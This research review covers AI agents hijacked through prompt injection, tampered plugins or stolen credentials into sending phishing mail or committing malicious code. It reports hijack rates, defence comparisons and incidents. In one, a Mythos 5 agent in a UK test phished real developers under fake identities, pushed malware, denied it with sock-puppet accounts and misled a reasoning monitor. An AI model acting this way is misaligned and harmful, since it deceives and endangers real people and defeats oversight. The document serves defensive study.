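# Phishing and malicious code from compromised AI agents, and the limits of automated review

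## AI agents with company accounts, and how they are compromised

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a mailbox or a code repository, over many steps, whereas a chatbot only returns text to the user. For example, an agent asked to forward last week's invoice to accounting searches the mailbox, opens a few messages, then writes a new one and sends it. Companies now give agents access to staff email and code repositories, through either an employee's account or a separate one.

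A compromised agent is one that acts against the interests of the account's owner. It can send phishing mail, meant to trick readers into handing over passwords, money or access, and it can submit malicious code to the company's software. Both arrive under a name that colleagues already know. Phishing sent from a genuine account inside an organisation to colleagues or contacts is called lateral phishing.

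### What an agent can do in a mailbox and a repository

The language model in an email agent acts on the mailbox only by writing text that names a tool and supplies details such as a recipient and a message body. Ordinary software, called the agent framework, carries out the request through the email provider's interface and returns the result to the model. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual tools, which search messages, create drafts, send mail and delete it. The model chooses each action based on the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, the mail retrieved so far and the available tools. Anyone who knows the address can add to the retrieved mail by sending a message.

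When an agent can only draft messages, a person decides whether to send them, but most products do not work that way. Of the 63 email-agent applications that Wu and colleagues tested, 57 carried out mailbox operations without asking the user to confirm, and the other six asked first when the operation was sensitive.

A code repository holds a project's files and the history of every change to them. A coding agent with write access can record a set of changes, called a commit, and open a pull request, which is a proposal to merge those changes into the project's main version after review. Some organisations let agents do the merge, and others reserve it for people. The agent can also reach systems outside the repository, because it often runs on a developer's machine with that developer's access, or inside the automated system that tests and builds the software, where passwords and keys for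 other services are also stored.

### Three routes to compromise

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker puts text in material an agent reads, and the agent wrongly treats it as instructions. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of how agents fail, traces the weakness to language models themselves, which do not reliably distinguish trusted instructions from other text. An agent that reads incoming mail is constantly exposed to untrusted text, so an attacker can target it by sending it an email, without a password or access to the victim's computer.

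Coding agents are exposed in the same way, through different channels. Strangers can post bug reports, known as issues, on code projects hosted on GitHub. The Hacker News (2026) reported a flaw, since patched, that let attackers use a hostile issue to take control of GitHub's Copilot agent and, through it, the repository. Microsoft (2026) found that a version of Anthropic's Claude Code for GitHub's build system could expose the secrets stored there when it processed untrusted content. Hostile text can also reach an agent through a tool that developers trust. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) describes tests that used an error-tracking tool this way. Tenet Security, which ran the tests and sells security for agents, reported an 85% success rate across the most popular coding agents.

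The second route bypasses the model's judgement. An attacker with a stolen password or access token can use the agent's account directly, and an attacker who tampers with an extension changes the agent itself. Extensions for coding agents bundle written instructions, code and connections to outside services. Red Hat (2026) points out that the operator of a connected service can change what it returns without a commit or review on the customer's side. An attack can also combine stolen credentials with a malicious extension. In a case described by Pillar Security, the attacker stole marketplace credentials from the security firm Aqua Security and published a malicious extension for a popular code editor. On the machines that installed it, the extension used developers' own coding agents to collect keys and access tokens.

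The third route involves no outsider. An agent that meets an obstacle may take a harmful step because it helps finish the task, such as sending a deceptive message to get an approval it lacks. The next section describes an incident of this kind during a UK test in July 2026. Filters that look for hostile text would find none in such a case. Limits on what the account can do apply regardless of the route.

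### Plugin4Shell: a tampered extension

A flaw that became public in September 2026 shows how the second route can affect even a careful organisation. Coding agents install plugins from marketplaces, which are catalogues pointing to code in other people's repositories. Because a repository's owner could change the code after review, a marketplace can pin a plugin to one reviewed snapshot, identified by a 40-character string.

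*Plugin4Shell*, published by the security company AIR on 17 September, reported that four widely used coding agents (Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI) requested the pinned snapshot of a plugin but never checked that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could make the agent install different code while the pin still appeared to be in effect. The employee using the agent did not need to click anything, and the new code ran with that employee's access to data and internal systems. Organisations that had reviewed and pinned every plugin were still exposed.

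The attacker must first control the repository, which could happen through a dishonest author, a stolen maintainer account or a change of ownership. All three are plausible, given that AIR had earlier reported the takeover of 925 agent skills (packages of instructions that agents load) already in use, which affected 134,000 agents.

AIR sells protection for agent add-ons, so its ranking of the danger deserves some caution, but the vendors' responses confirm that the flaw is real. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, reported on 21 September that Anthropic and OpenAI had fixed it, that Microsoft had shipped no fix for Copilot, and that Google would not fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product. Digital Matters, in *Plugin4Shell* (2026), matched the Codex fix to an entry in OpenAI's public change log but found no mention of the problem in the release notes for Anthropic's fixed version.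 An administrator who relied on those notes to schedule updates would have seen no reason to hurry. On 27 September, Digital Matters still found no sign of a fix for Copilot.

### How often attackers can hijack an email agent

In the most direct test, Wu and colleagues built email agents from four common frameworks and six language models and attacked them 480 times with a new method that relies on a false claim about the state of the mailbox. Each attack aimed to leak private mail, send phishing mail to a contact, give the user a false answer, or damage the mailbox. The method succeeded in 353 trials (73.54%), and its success rate for phishing mail alone was 67.5%. Older generic attacks, which openly compete with the user's request, succeeded in only 4.58 to 8.13% of trials under the same conditions. Across the four outcomes, the new method succeeded least often against Claude Sonnet 4.6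 (57.5%) and most often against DeepSeek-V3.2 (85%).

The researchers then tested the method on the 63 real applications, varying the language model and the email provider to make 870 test cases. They could retry after a failure, and they eventually hijacked the agent in every case, with fewer than two attempts on average. To avoid harming anyone, they tested only whether the agent would leak planted private messages to an account they controlled, so the 100% figure is not a success rate for phishing. Still, to leak the messages, the agent had to search a mailbox and email out what it found, which are most of the steps that phishing requires. Of the 67 vendors the team contacted, 22 acknowledged the risk, and the flaws were still unfixed when the study came out.

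The same study compared defences against the new attack:

| Defence | Attacks that still succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 73.54% |
| General warnings or markers added to the prompt | 71.25–72.92% |
| A language model that screens for suspicious text | 69.58–71.04% |
| A prompt telling the agent to distrust unverified claims about the mailbox | 60.63% |
| A monitor that compares the agent's actions with the user's task | 37.50% |
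| Task-specific limits on which tools the agent may use | 26.67% |
| A check of the mailbox's real state before the agent acts | 0% |

The weak defences rely on a language model to judge from the text alone whether a claim is true. The successful defence instead queries the email provider over an authenticated connection to verify the claimed state of the mailbox, then checks that the proposed action and recipient fit the user's request. The attack succeeded in none of the 480 trials against this defence, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.6%. A more serious limit is that the researchers designed the check for the attack used in these trials. A false claim about something else, such as a manager's approval, would have to be checked against a different source.

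Other studies give very different hijack rates, largely because they count different things. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, reported on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attempt counted only if the agent performed the harmful action and its final answer to the user gave no hint of it. In the other nine, only the action or only the answer was judged. Success per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the whole conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers would rarely have this advantage, so Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on vulnerability to a single message, although the averages also include many clumsy attempts.

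A low success rate per attempt gives limited protection, because email costs almost nothing to send and an attacker can try many times. If each message had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who sent 200 would have a 63% chance of at least one hijack. Real attempts are not independent, however, and 200 strange messages may well attract attention.

Hostile mail can also simply persuade an agent, as it does people. *AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) first tested six agents on phishing mail from older public collections, and all six caught every message and complied with none. A program then revised the mail in response to the agents' behaviour, but was not allowed to use fake system messages or open attempts to override instructions. Of nine agents tested on the adapted mail, four detected fewer than 10% of the phishing messages and complied with more than 45% of the malicious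 requests. A perfect score on old phishing mail is therefore weak evidence that an agent will resist adapted mail. The test scored the actions the agents chose and the replies they drafted, and nothing was sent.

### Whether injection can ever be ruled out

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate requests. In one example, an email asks for a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. That statement may be true or false, and it contains no suspicious command. An agent that ignores all such statements will also ignore real approvals.

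The formal version compares two situations. In the first, the approval is real and paying the refund is right. In the second, an attacker has produced the same message, and nothing the agent can verify contradicts it. Since the agent has identical information in both situations, it must act with the same probability, *p*. It carries out the attack with probability *p* and wrongly refuses the honest request with probability 1 − *p*. The two error rates add up to one, and training on the same information cannot lower the sum.

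An experiment by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave the argument some practical support. They used a model to write messages meant to make an email assistant send mail when its user had asked only for a summary. The initial messages worked in 0.67% of cases. With up to 15 rounds of revision in each of three parallel runs, the attacker succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. Two commercial-style filters for injected text, both from Meta, did little better than chance, or worse, at distinguishing emails that falsely claimed authority from otherwise identical neutral ones.

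One argument against a pessimistic reading of the theorem is that it applies only where two situations look the same to the agent, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state that they do not prove such pairs will always exist. An agent can tell two situations apart using cryptographic proof of who sent a message, a company record of approvals, or a question to the user. In Wu and colleagues' study, the mailbox check made an unverifiable claim verifiable, and the attack stopped. A company can also restrict the agent's actions, whatever its reasoning. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, such restrictions provide strong guarantees but reduce flexibility. For example, an agent that cannot write to outside addresses will not phish a customer, even if someone deceives it.

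How low the risk can go depends mainly on how much of a company's correspondence a machine can check. There is often a record to check an invoice or approval against, but usually none for a supplier's remark that a client is growing impatient. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue, against the optimists, that attackers can invent new contexts endlessly while each verification method covers only some of them. That seems right for an agent that must act alone on any request it receives, but the objection is much weaker for an agent with a narrow job, good records to consult and a person to ask. The argument doesn't rule out very low risk for those agents, though the evidence so far shows only what *Trustworthy Agentic AI* calls "partial risk reduction, not a general solution".

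### What makes agents resist

The choice of model affects how easily an agent can be hijacked, but Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between a model's capability and its robustness. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, was both highly capable and the easiest to hijack.

The software around the model changes the result too. In *ClawSafety*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 2,520 trials on personal agents with access to files, email and the web. Attacks succeeded in 40% of cases against the best of five models and 75% against the worst. Hostile text in skill files worked most often, at 69.4% on average, ahead of email at 60.5% and web pages at 38.4%, which roughly follows how much trust agents place in each source. When the researchers moved Claude Sonnet 4.6 to a different agent framework, the attack success rate rose from 40.0% to 48.6% overall and from 45.0% to 62.5% for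 email. On the main framework, however, Sonnet 4.6 never forwarded credentials or took a destructive action, while GPT-5.1 did so in roughly 60% of the relevant cases.

Clear instructions make agents less likely to act on unapproved requests, and they take little effort to write. In one of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests, an internal email combined a task the agent was allowed to do with a request to write to an outsider, which the user had not approved. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of scenarios and GPT-5.4 in 34%. When the user had stated that external messages needed sign-off, the rates fell to 12% and zero, respectively. A record of earlier, legitimate requests also helped, though less. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of out-of-scope requests without such a record and 7.0% with one, and the rates for two other models fell by eight to twelve percentage points.

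Poorly chosen instructions can undo all this. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) tested 11 models as email agents under 10 system prompts. One small model, GPT-4o-mini, let through less than 1% of phishing messages with a prompt that put security first, but 97% with one that stressed efficiency.

Training against injection has had mixed results. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared a Llama model with a version trained to resist injection, in a setting where the user had authorised reading but not sending. When emails falsely claimed authority, the ordinary model sent mail in 54.0% of cases and the trained one in 88.2%. *RAISED* (2026) describes a different problem, in which some trained agents begin a permitted task but stop before an authorised step because that step depends on guidance in a tool's output. According to *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026), agents that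 reason before acting decide to follow an injection during that reasoning, not when they read it, which may give a monitor a little time to intervene.

### The path of an email

When a compromised agent sends a phishing message, the recipient's mail server first applies email authentication. SPF checks that the sending server may send for the domain, and DKIM checks a cryptographic signature. DMARC checks that a domain verified by either method matches the visible sender's domain, and specifies how to handle failures. Because these checks verify only where a message came from, phishing from a genuine account normally passes (see the section on mail records). A filter then scores the message for signs of spam or phishing and may quarantine it. Messages that aren't blocked reach the recipient, who may be a person or another agent.

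A filter's usefulness depends on the base rate, which is how common attacks are among the messages it examines, and the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless messages it flags. If a company receives 10,000 messages a week and 10 are phishing, the base rate is 0.1%. Even a filter that catches nine of the ten and has a false positive rate of 1% would flag about 100 of the 9,990 harmless messages. Staff would then face about 109 alerts, of which nine are real.

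Published test results tend to hide this effect. Litvak's best prompts caught up to 93.7% of phishing with a false positive rate of 3.8%, on a test set in which half the messages were phishing. At the same rates, the invented company would get about 380 false alarms while catching nine phishing messages. Litvak also found that false alarms rose sharply on legitimate mail with links to a domain other than the sender's. Such mail is routine in real offices but was rare in the main test set.

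### The path of a code change

A software change goes through more checks than an email does. Reviewers see a diff in the pull request, which shows the lines added, removed or altered. Automated review follows, and can include static analysis, which examines code without running it by matching patterns or tracing data, and an LLM reviewer, a language model that comments on the change, approves it or blocks it. A person may then have to approve the change, depending on the repository's approval rules, which a later section covers. After the merge, the build system packages the new version and releases it to servers or customers. Rejecting a bad change before the merge takes a few minutes, but after release someone has to find every machine running it.

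Base rates are also a problem for pull request review, since nearly all pull requests are honest. Some changes never go through that review because they produce no diff in the company's repository, as when a plugin alters a coding agent on a developer's laptop or an outside service starts returning different text.

Reviewers look for both accidental vulnerabilities and malicious code, which are easy to confuse. An accidental vulnerability is a mistake that an attacker could later exploit, such as a missing check on a password field. Malicious code is code that someone added to do harm. A missing check could be either, depending on the intent behind it, and the diff may look identical. Some malicious code contains no mistake, such as a few lines written to copy access keys to an outside address. A tool's record of finding programmers' errors is therefore weak evidence of how well it will catch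 an attacker, who can tailor the change to the reviewer. A hijacked agent complicates review further, because the request behind the pull request and the account that submits it are both genuine. In one type of scenario in Dziemian and colleagues' competition, a user asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and hostile text directs it to add a hidden way into the software instead.

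## Case reports: agents that sent phishing mail or submitted malicious code

The fullest public account of an AI agent that both phished people and submitted malicious code comes from a test that went wrong. On 4 August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, disclosed that an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had emailed real developers under false names and tried to get malware into a real open-source project. The agent did this in pursuit of the task AISI had set, and no outsider had hijacked it.

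### A cyber test with open internet access

The task took place on a cyber range, a simulated network in which an agent has to find a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two such ranges, with seven models and 122 runs in total. The agents worked in virtual machines isolated from AISI's other systems, but they could reach the open internet to download tools. To measure the most the models could do, AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous activity in the public versions of these models. The prompts did not tell the agents to leave the live internet alone or to avoid manipulating people.

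In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the number of Mythos 5 runs involved, which completes the breakdown:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
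| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by a single agent rather than separate attacks. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) also warns against comparing the two models on these figures, because AISI did not establish that they ran under matching conditions.

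### Thirty-four hours on the wrong project

The agent chose its target by mistake. It searched the internet for anything connected to the exercise and followed a keyword to an unrelated developer's repository. Through that repository it found a second developer, whose email domain happened to match an entry in the test machine's network records. The agent then planned to put malicious code into the second developer's software and wait for an automatic update to deliver it to a machine inside the range. Neither developer had anything to do with AISI, and the plan could not have worked.

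The agent opened a pull request to myNetwork, a program that scans networks. The pull request contained a working bug fix and hidden malware. The Hacker News reports that if the maintainer had merged it, the malware would have reached anyone developing the program and anyone who later downloaded its installers.

The agent also tried to get around the maintainer's decision. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that it sent targeted phishing emails, some with malicious downloads, to the maintainer and another developer. The emails were meant to obtain GitHub credentials so that the agent could merge the pull request itself. It also posted a bug report on another of the maintainer's projects, with a prompt injection meant for the maintainer's coding agent. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* adds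 that the agent sent the emails under invented identities and urged the developers to accept the change.

According to Reuters (2026), Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas who was looking for projects to improve his portfolio, noticed the pull request and posted a public warning that it contained malware. The agent denied this. It then used a second account, in the name of an engineer based in Germany, to back up the first and press the maintainer to accept the code. It also rewrote the pull request and claimed that the malicious part was an accidental leftover.

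Demir believed he was arguing with two people. He told Reuters that their detailed replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". He settled the matter by running the code in an isolated environment and asking Anthropic's Claude chatbot to help assess it. The isolation mattered because the agent briefly had access to that environment, according to Willison's (2026) description of a diagram from AISI's technical report. The maintainer came to agree with Demir and rejected the pull request "for security reasons" about 34 hours after the agent began.

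### Which checks worked, and which did not

According to AISI's summary, a human maintainer caught the malicious code. According to the fuller accounts, most of the credit belongs to Demir, who had no role in the project and found the pull request by chance. Nobody can know whether the maintainer would have spotted the malware without him. The agent could submit code and argue for it, but it still needed the maintainer's approval or stolen credentials to merge anything.

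The argument on the project's page had only made Demir less sure. Two accounts that agreed with each other looked like two opinions, but one agent wrote both. Running the code gave him evidence that the agent could not explain away. Claude's help is weaker evidence for automated review than it may seem, because Demir already suspected this change and asked about it directly, while an LLM reviewer that examines every pull request gets no such hint.

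GitHub suspended one of the agent's accounts after it created several malicious repositories, and the agent appealed. The agent could still use other accounts, and GitHub did not permanently suspend the fake personas until later.

AISI's first warning came on the morning of 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, when general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff found the malicious pull request, and within an hour of the alert they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. They later reviewed all 122 runs, which contained more than 212,000 messages according to The Record. AISI had no system for monitoring the agents' actions in real time, but has since said it will introduce one. It found no real-world harm from the agents' behaviour, but concluded that several attempts had failed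 only narrowly, because people were alert rather than because a reliable technical barrier stopped them.

### Did the agent know that its targets were real?

AISI could not say in August how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. The answer affects how much the case should worry anyone else. If the agent sincerely believed the developers were characters in an exercise, it was mistaken about its surroundings, and better labels and tighter network limits might be enough to fix the problem.

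A fault in the test partly supports that reading. In some runs, agents on the newer, harder range received the prompt written for the older one, so they wrongly concluded that no solution existed within the rules. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive methods, but it also found the behaviour in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed.

Willison finds the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given that AISI had removed the safeguards and left internet access open. AISI accepts that its choices made the incident possible. But internet access alone does not explain the agent's conduct, since 112 of the 122 runs had the same access and stayed within the test.

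AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this question experimentally in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, working closely with Anthropic. Long-running agents periodically replace their full history with a written summary to save space. The researchers took such a summary from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious change, and added statements that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, or that the agent was on the real internet. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, using a simulator to supply the results of its actions so that nothing reached the outside world. Separately, they asked the model directly whether an attack would hurt a real person and whether it was in scope.

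After about four added statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but even after all 16 it went ahead with the attack in every sample. The researchers then added a section to the summary that explicitly told the model not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. The instruction greatly reduced attacks, but one that fails 12% of the time is no substitute for a limit on permissions. A model may also give less weight to a rule in a summary than to one in the main prompt, where developers would normally put it.

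Järviniemi and colleagues describe the pattern as motivated reasoning. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the repository held a file of instructions for Claude, but a human developer who uses a coding assistant would keep the same file. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers identified was for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the model had simply been confused, one would expect mistakes in both directions.

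Other models behaved similarly, though less markedly. Six of the seven models compared frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, but its clean record is hard to interpret because its reasoning more often mentioned that it might be in an alignment test. All of these follow-up experiments were simulated, so models that called their surroundings simulated were correct in these cases. The researchers argue that evaluators should still treat harmful conduct as important evidence, partly because the same reasoning was applied to real people in the July incident.

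### How far the case applies to company agents

The agent in the July case used GitHub accounts and email addresses that it had just created, and the developers had never heard of the people it claimed to be. A compromised agent inside a company would have a familiar name and might already have permission to merge code. Maintainers have much less reason to be wary of an account that fixed bugs last week than of a stranger making a first contribution, so the July case is not evidence of how recipients would respond to a compromised internal agent.

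In other respects, an attack was more likely in the test than it would be in an office. AISI had asked for a break-in on a simulated network, while a company agent usually gets tasks such as sorting invoices. AISI had also switched off safeguards that would probably have mattered. Anthropic checked its safeguards against three separate incidents from its own cyber tests. It found that the classifiers that ship with Claude Fable 5, a general-release model, would have blocked all three, and that the filter on autonomous actions in products such as Claude Code would have blocked two. These results are for other incidents and come from the company that makes the filters, but they suggest that the public versions would have met obstacles that the tested ones did not.

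AISI observed a small number of events under very specific conditions. It sees no clear sign of similar activity outside testing and cannot yet say how likely such activity is elsewhere.

### A malicious package that no one had to approve

In one of the incidents in Anthropic's own tests, unlike in the myNetwork case, the malicious code reached other people's machines. Mythos 5 was again working on a cybersecurity exercise. According to its prompt, it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and 15 systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a real security vendor's database.

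The isolation of the test environment was the first check to fail. The second difference from myNetwork is that a new package on PyPI, unlike a pull request, needs no maintainer's approval, so anyone with an account can publish one. This may explain why the same model succeeded on PyPI but failed at the project, where a person had to approve its code. Two incidents are too few to prove this, especially since the targets and methods also differed, but the explanation fits what happened at each step.

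No check caught the package in time. Anthropic later found the incident while searching about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed it on 30 July. It first described this and two similar incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to the internet as a simulation in their reasoning. After further experiments, it withdrew that explanation and attributed the behaviour to recklessness and biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue.

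Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the behaviour. The newer monitors, which can block an action as it happens, did so reliably. A different kind of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event and looks for sabotage or extreme recklessness, would have missed the PyPI incident because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated and no one was being harmed. A company that audits its agents by reading their explanations could be misled in the same way. Records of an agent's actions, such as the addresses it wrote to and the packages it published, do not depend on those explanations.

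### An assistant inside a hijacked mailbox

The agents in the test incidents had plenty of initiative but no trusted identity. The security company Barracuda staged roughly the opposite situation for the Black Hat conference in August 2026. In its *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat*, human attackers who have already taken over an employee's email account use the Microsoft Copilot assistant built into it.

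The attackers had the assistant search the employee's mail to find out who held senior positions and which conversations were under way. It drafted a message to the chief executive in the employee's writing style, based on a real exchange between the two. It also helped the attackers hide security alerts and, at the end, find and delete the messages that would have revealed the attack.

The chief executive clicked the link in the message, and the attackers took over that account as well. They asked its assistant for a briefing on recent financial emails. Within seconds it produced a list that included a transfer of $247,500 awaiting final approval. The assistant then drafted a message in the chief executive's style asking the finance team to change the recipient's bank details. The finance team made the change and sent the money to the attackers' account.

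Every message came from a genuine account and so passed email authentication. The content also showed few signs of fraud, because the payment was real and the tone was right. The finance team replied to confirm the change, but the attackers controlled the chief executive's mailbox and intercepted the reply. Out-of-band confirmation, which means checking a request through a second channel that its sender does not control, would have avoided this. It is usually done by phoning the chief executive on a known number. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, lists a second check on financial transactions among the recommended defences, along with monitoring for suspicious mailbox rules and tighter limits on what AI assistants can access.

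Barracuda states that the attack is not fundamentally new and that the assistant gave the attackers no access beyond what the stolen accounts already had. It claims that the assistant made the attack faster and easier. This is plausible, since reading months of someone else's correspondence takes time, and attackers who have just broken in may lose access at any moment. But Barracuda reports no comparison with attackers who did the same work by hand, so the demonstration does not measure how much time or effort the assistant saved.

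The $247,500 figure calls for the same caution. Barracuda, which sells email security, designed the scenario and ends its account by describing the products that it says would have caught the attack. It does not explain how it arrived at the responses of the chief executive and the finance team. The outcome therefore shows that the steps fit together, but not how often real staff would go along with them.

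The assistant in this demonstration also never acted on its own, since people chose each step and typed each request. Neither case tested the combination that most concerns defenders, an agent with Mythos 5's persistence and access to an employee's real mailbox.

### Amazon Q and Cline: attacks on the coding tools themselves

Criminals and pranksters have also targeted the coding agents that developers install. In July 2025, an intruder added instructions to the public repository of Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant, for the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon shipped the change in version 1.84.0 of the assistant's Visual Studio Code extension.

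Amazon's security bulletin traced the intrusion to an access token in the project's build system that had broader permissions than it needed. The token let the intruder add code without the approval that an outsider's change should require, and the inspection before release failed to catch the code, so it shipped with the extension. Outside researchers reported the problem when the extension was already on users' machines. Amazon found that a syntax error had kept the malicious code from running. The company revoked the credentials and issued a clean version.

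The attack on Cline, an open-source coding agent, followed a public warning to its developers. On 9 February 2026 the security researcher Adnan Khan described a weakness in the AI agent that sorted bug reports on Cline's repository. A malicious bug report could hijack that agent and give an attacker a route to the credentials that Cline used to publish new versions. Cline quickly fixed the weakness and began replacing the credentials, but one publishing token remained valid.

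On 17 February someone used that token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. The version also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, without users asking for it. It stayed up for about eight hours and was downloaded roughly 4,000 times before Cline replaced it. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, so the damage was small compared with what the attacker could have done with the same access. The revocation of stolen credentials had failed, and code review could not help because the attacker published straight to the registry without opening a pull request. Cline later moved publishing to its automated build system, so it no longer needs a long-lived token that someone could steal.

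In both attacks, and in the case of the stolen marketplace credentials that Pillar Security described, the attackers obtained credentials that let them skip human review of the code, so they didn't need to deceive a reviewer. Better reviewers, human or automated, would have made no difference unless the organisation also made review impossible to skip.

### XZ Utils: the same approach at human speed

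The attempt to win over a maintainer with helpful contributions and friendly accounts has a human precedent in the case of XZ Utils, a set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux. For years a single volunteer maintained the project. From 2021 a contributor using the name Jia Tan sent in useful changes. In 2022 other accounts, which appeared to belong to ordinary users, complained about slow progress and pressed the volunteer to share control. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and, in February and March 2024, released two versions with a hidden backdoor that could have let its makers into many servers. No one has publicly established who was behind the name.

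Review failed here because the attacker had become one of the reviewers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor after noticing that remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published his findings on 29 March 2024, before the affected versions had reached most of the stable Linux releases that companies run.

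The persona behind the XZ Utils attack spent more than two years earning trust, while the agent in AISI's test spent 34 hours and earned very little. Its haste probably helped Demir, since an unknown account that insists on a quick merge looks suspicious. Building trust as patiently as the XZ attacker did takes a lot of human work, however, and agents may change that most. Piergiorgio Ladisa, a researcher on software supply chains, told Reuters that autonomous agents could dramatically increase the scale of such attempts. An agent could maintain many helpful personas at once for months at little expense, though there is no known case of one doing so.

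A company may trust an AI agent with commit rights much as the XZ Utils project trusted Jia Tan, the maintainer who added a backdoor in 2024. The agent has a record of useful work, and colleagues expect to see its name on changes. An attacker who takes it over gets that reputation without having to build it.

### Possibility and frequency

A single well-documented case is enough to show that something can happen. Events in July 2026 showed that an AI agent can deceive real people without being told to, and that an agent can sustain an attack on a software project for more than a day. A case can also show where an attack stopped. Only the attack on myNetwork was stopped by a check designed for that purpose, the maintainer's refusal. An intruder's typing error stopped the attack on Amazon Q's users, and a slow login exposed the one on XZ Utils.

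The known cases don't show how often such attacks happen, because they are not a representative sample. A laboratory records everything its agents do and can search the records later, but a criminal's agent leaves no transcript for investigators, and attacks that nobody notices are never reported. Laboratory searches can also miss incidents. Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which came to light in August when staff were assembling files for an outside reviewer. AISI has begun to scan about 40,000 older test records for similar behaviour.

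The available figures vary widely with how they were obtained. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs for AISI, or 21%. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used. If they had been, the result would be compatible with a true rate of about 11% to 35%. In a simulated exercise that Anthropic built with no solution within the rules, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. When Järviniemi and colleagues restarted Mythos 5 just before the attack, with all 16 added statements, the figure was 100%. Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts and found only the four incidents it already knew of, but just 9.2 million showed enough signs of internet access to need a closer look.

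These figures are useful for comparing models under identical conditions, but they don't estimate how often an agent in a company mailbox or repository will act against its owner. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newer model made such attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 when all three were tested in simulations with the classifiers off. This result is evidence against the assumption that each new model will be safer than the last.

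## Experiments on phishing mail written by language models

To estimate what share of people would fall for phishing mail from an AI agent, researchers send harmless test messages and measure the click rate, the percentage of recipients who click the link. The incidents of July 2026 don't provide such an estimate. Several recent experiments used language models to write spear phishing, which is phishing tailored to a particular person or group.

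### A field experiment at a German university

The largest test of individually tailored mail is *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, which Czybik, Kouam and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They sent test phishing emails to 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig. Web searches had found public information about 4,010 of them. A language model used that information to write a separate message to each of 3,310 people, and a senior researcher with expertise in phishing did the same by hand for 100 others. The remaining 4,331 employees got generic mail, either a fake password notice written by people or a survey invitation written by a model. All the mail came from addresses outside the university.

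| Type of mail | Sent | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by people | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by a model | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Personalised by a model | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a person | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

The 10.0% rate is a share of messages sent, while the other rates are shares of messages delivered. As a share of messages delivered, it would be 10.4%.

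Personalisation by a model nearly doubled the click rate compared with generic mail sent to people who had public information online. Of the 600 people in that comparison group, 32 clicked, or 5.3%. Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation almost triples the rate, because they compare it with the 3.9% click rate for both kinds of generic mail together. This overstates the effect somewhat, since most recipients of generic mail had no public information online, and those people clicked less than the rest.

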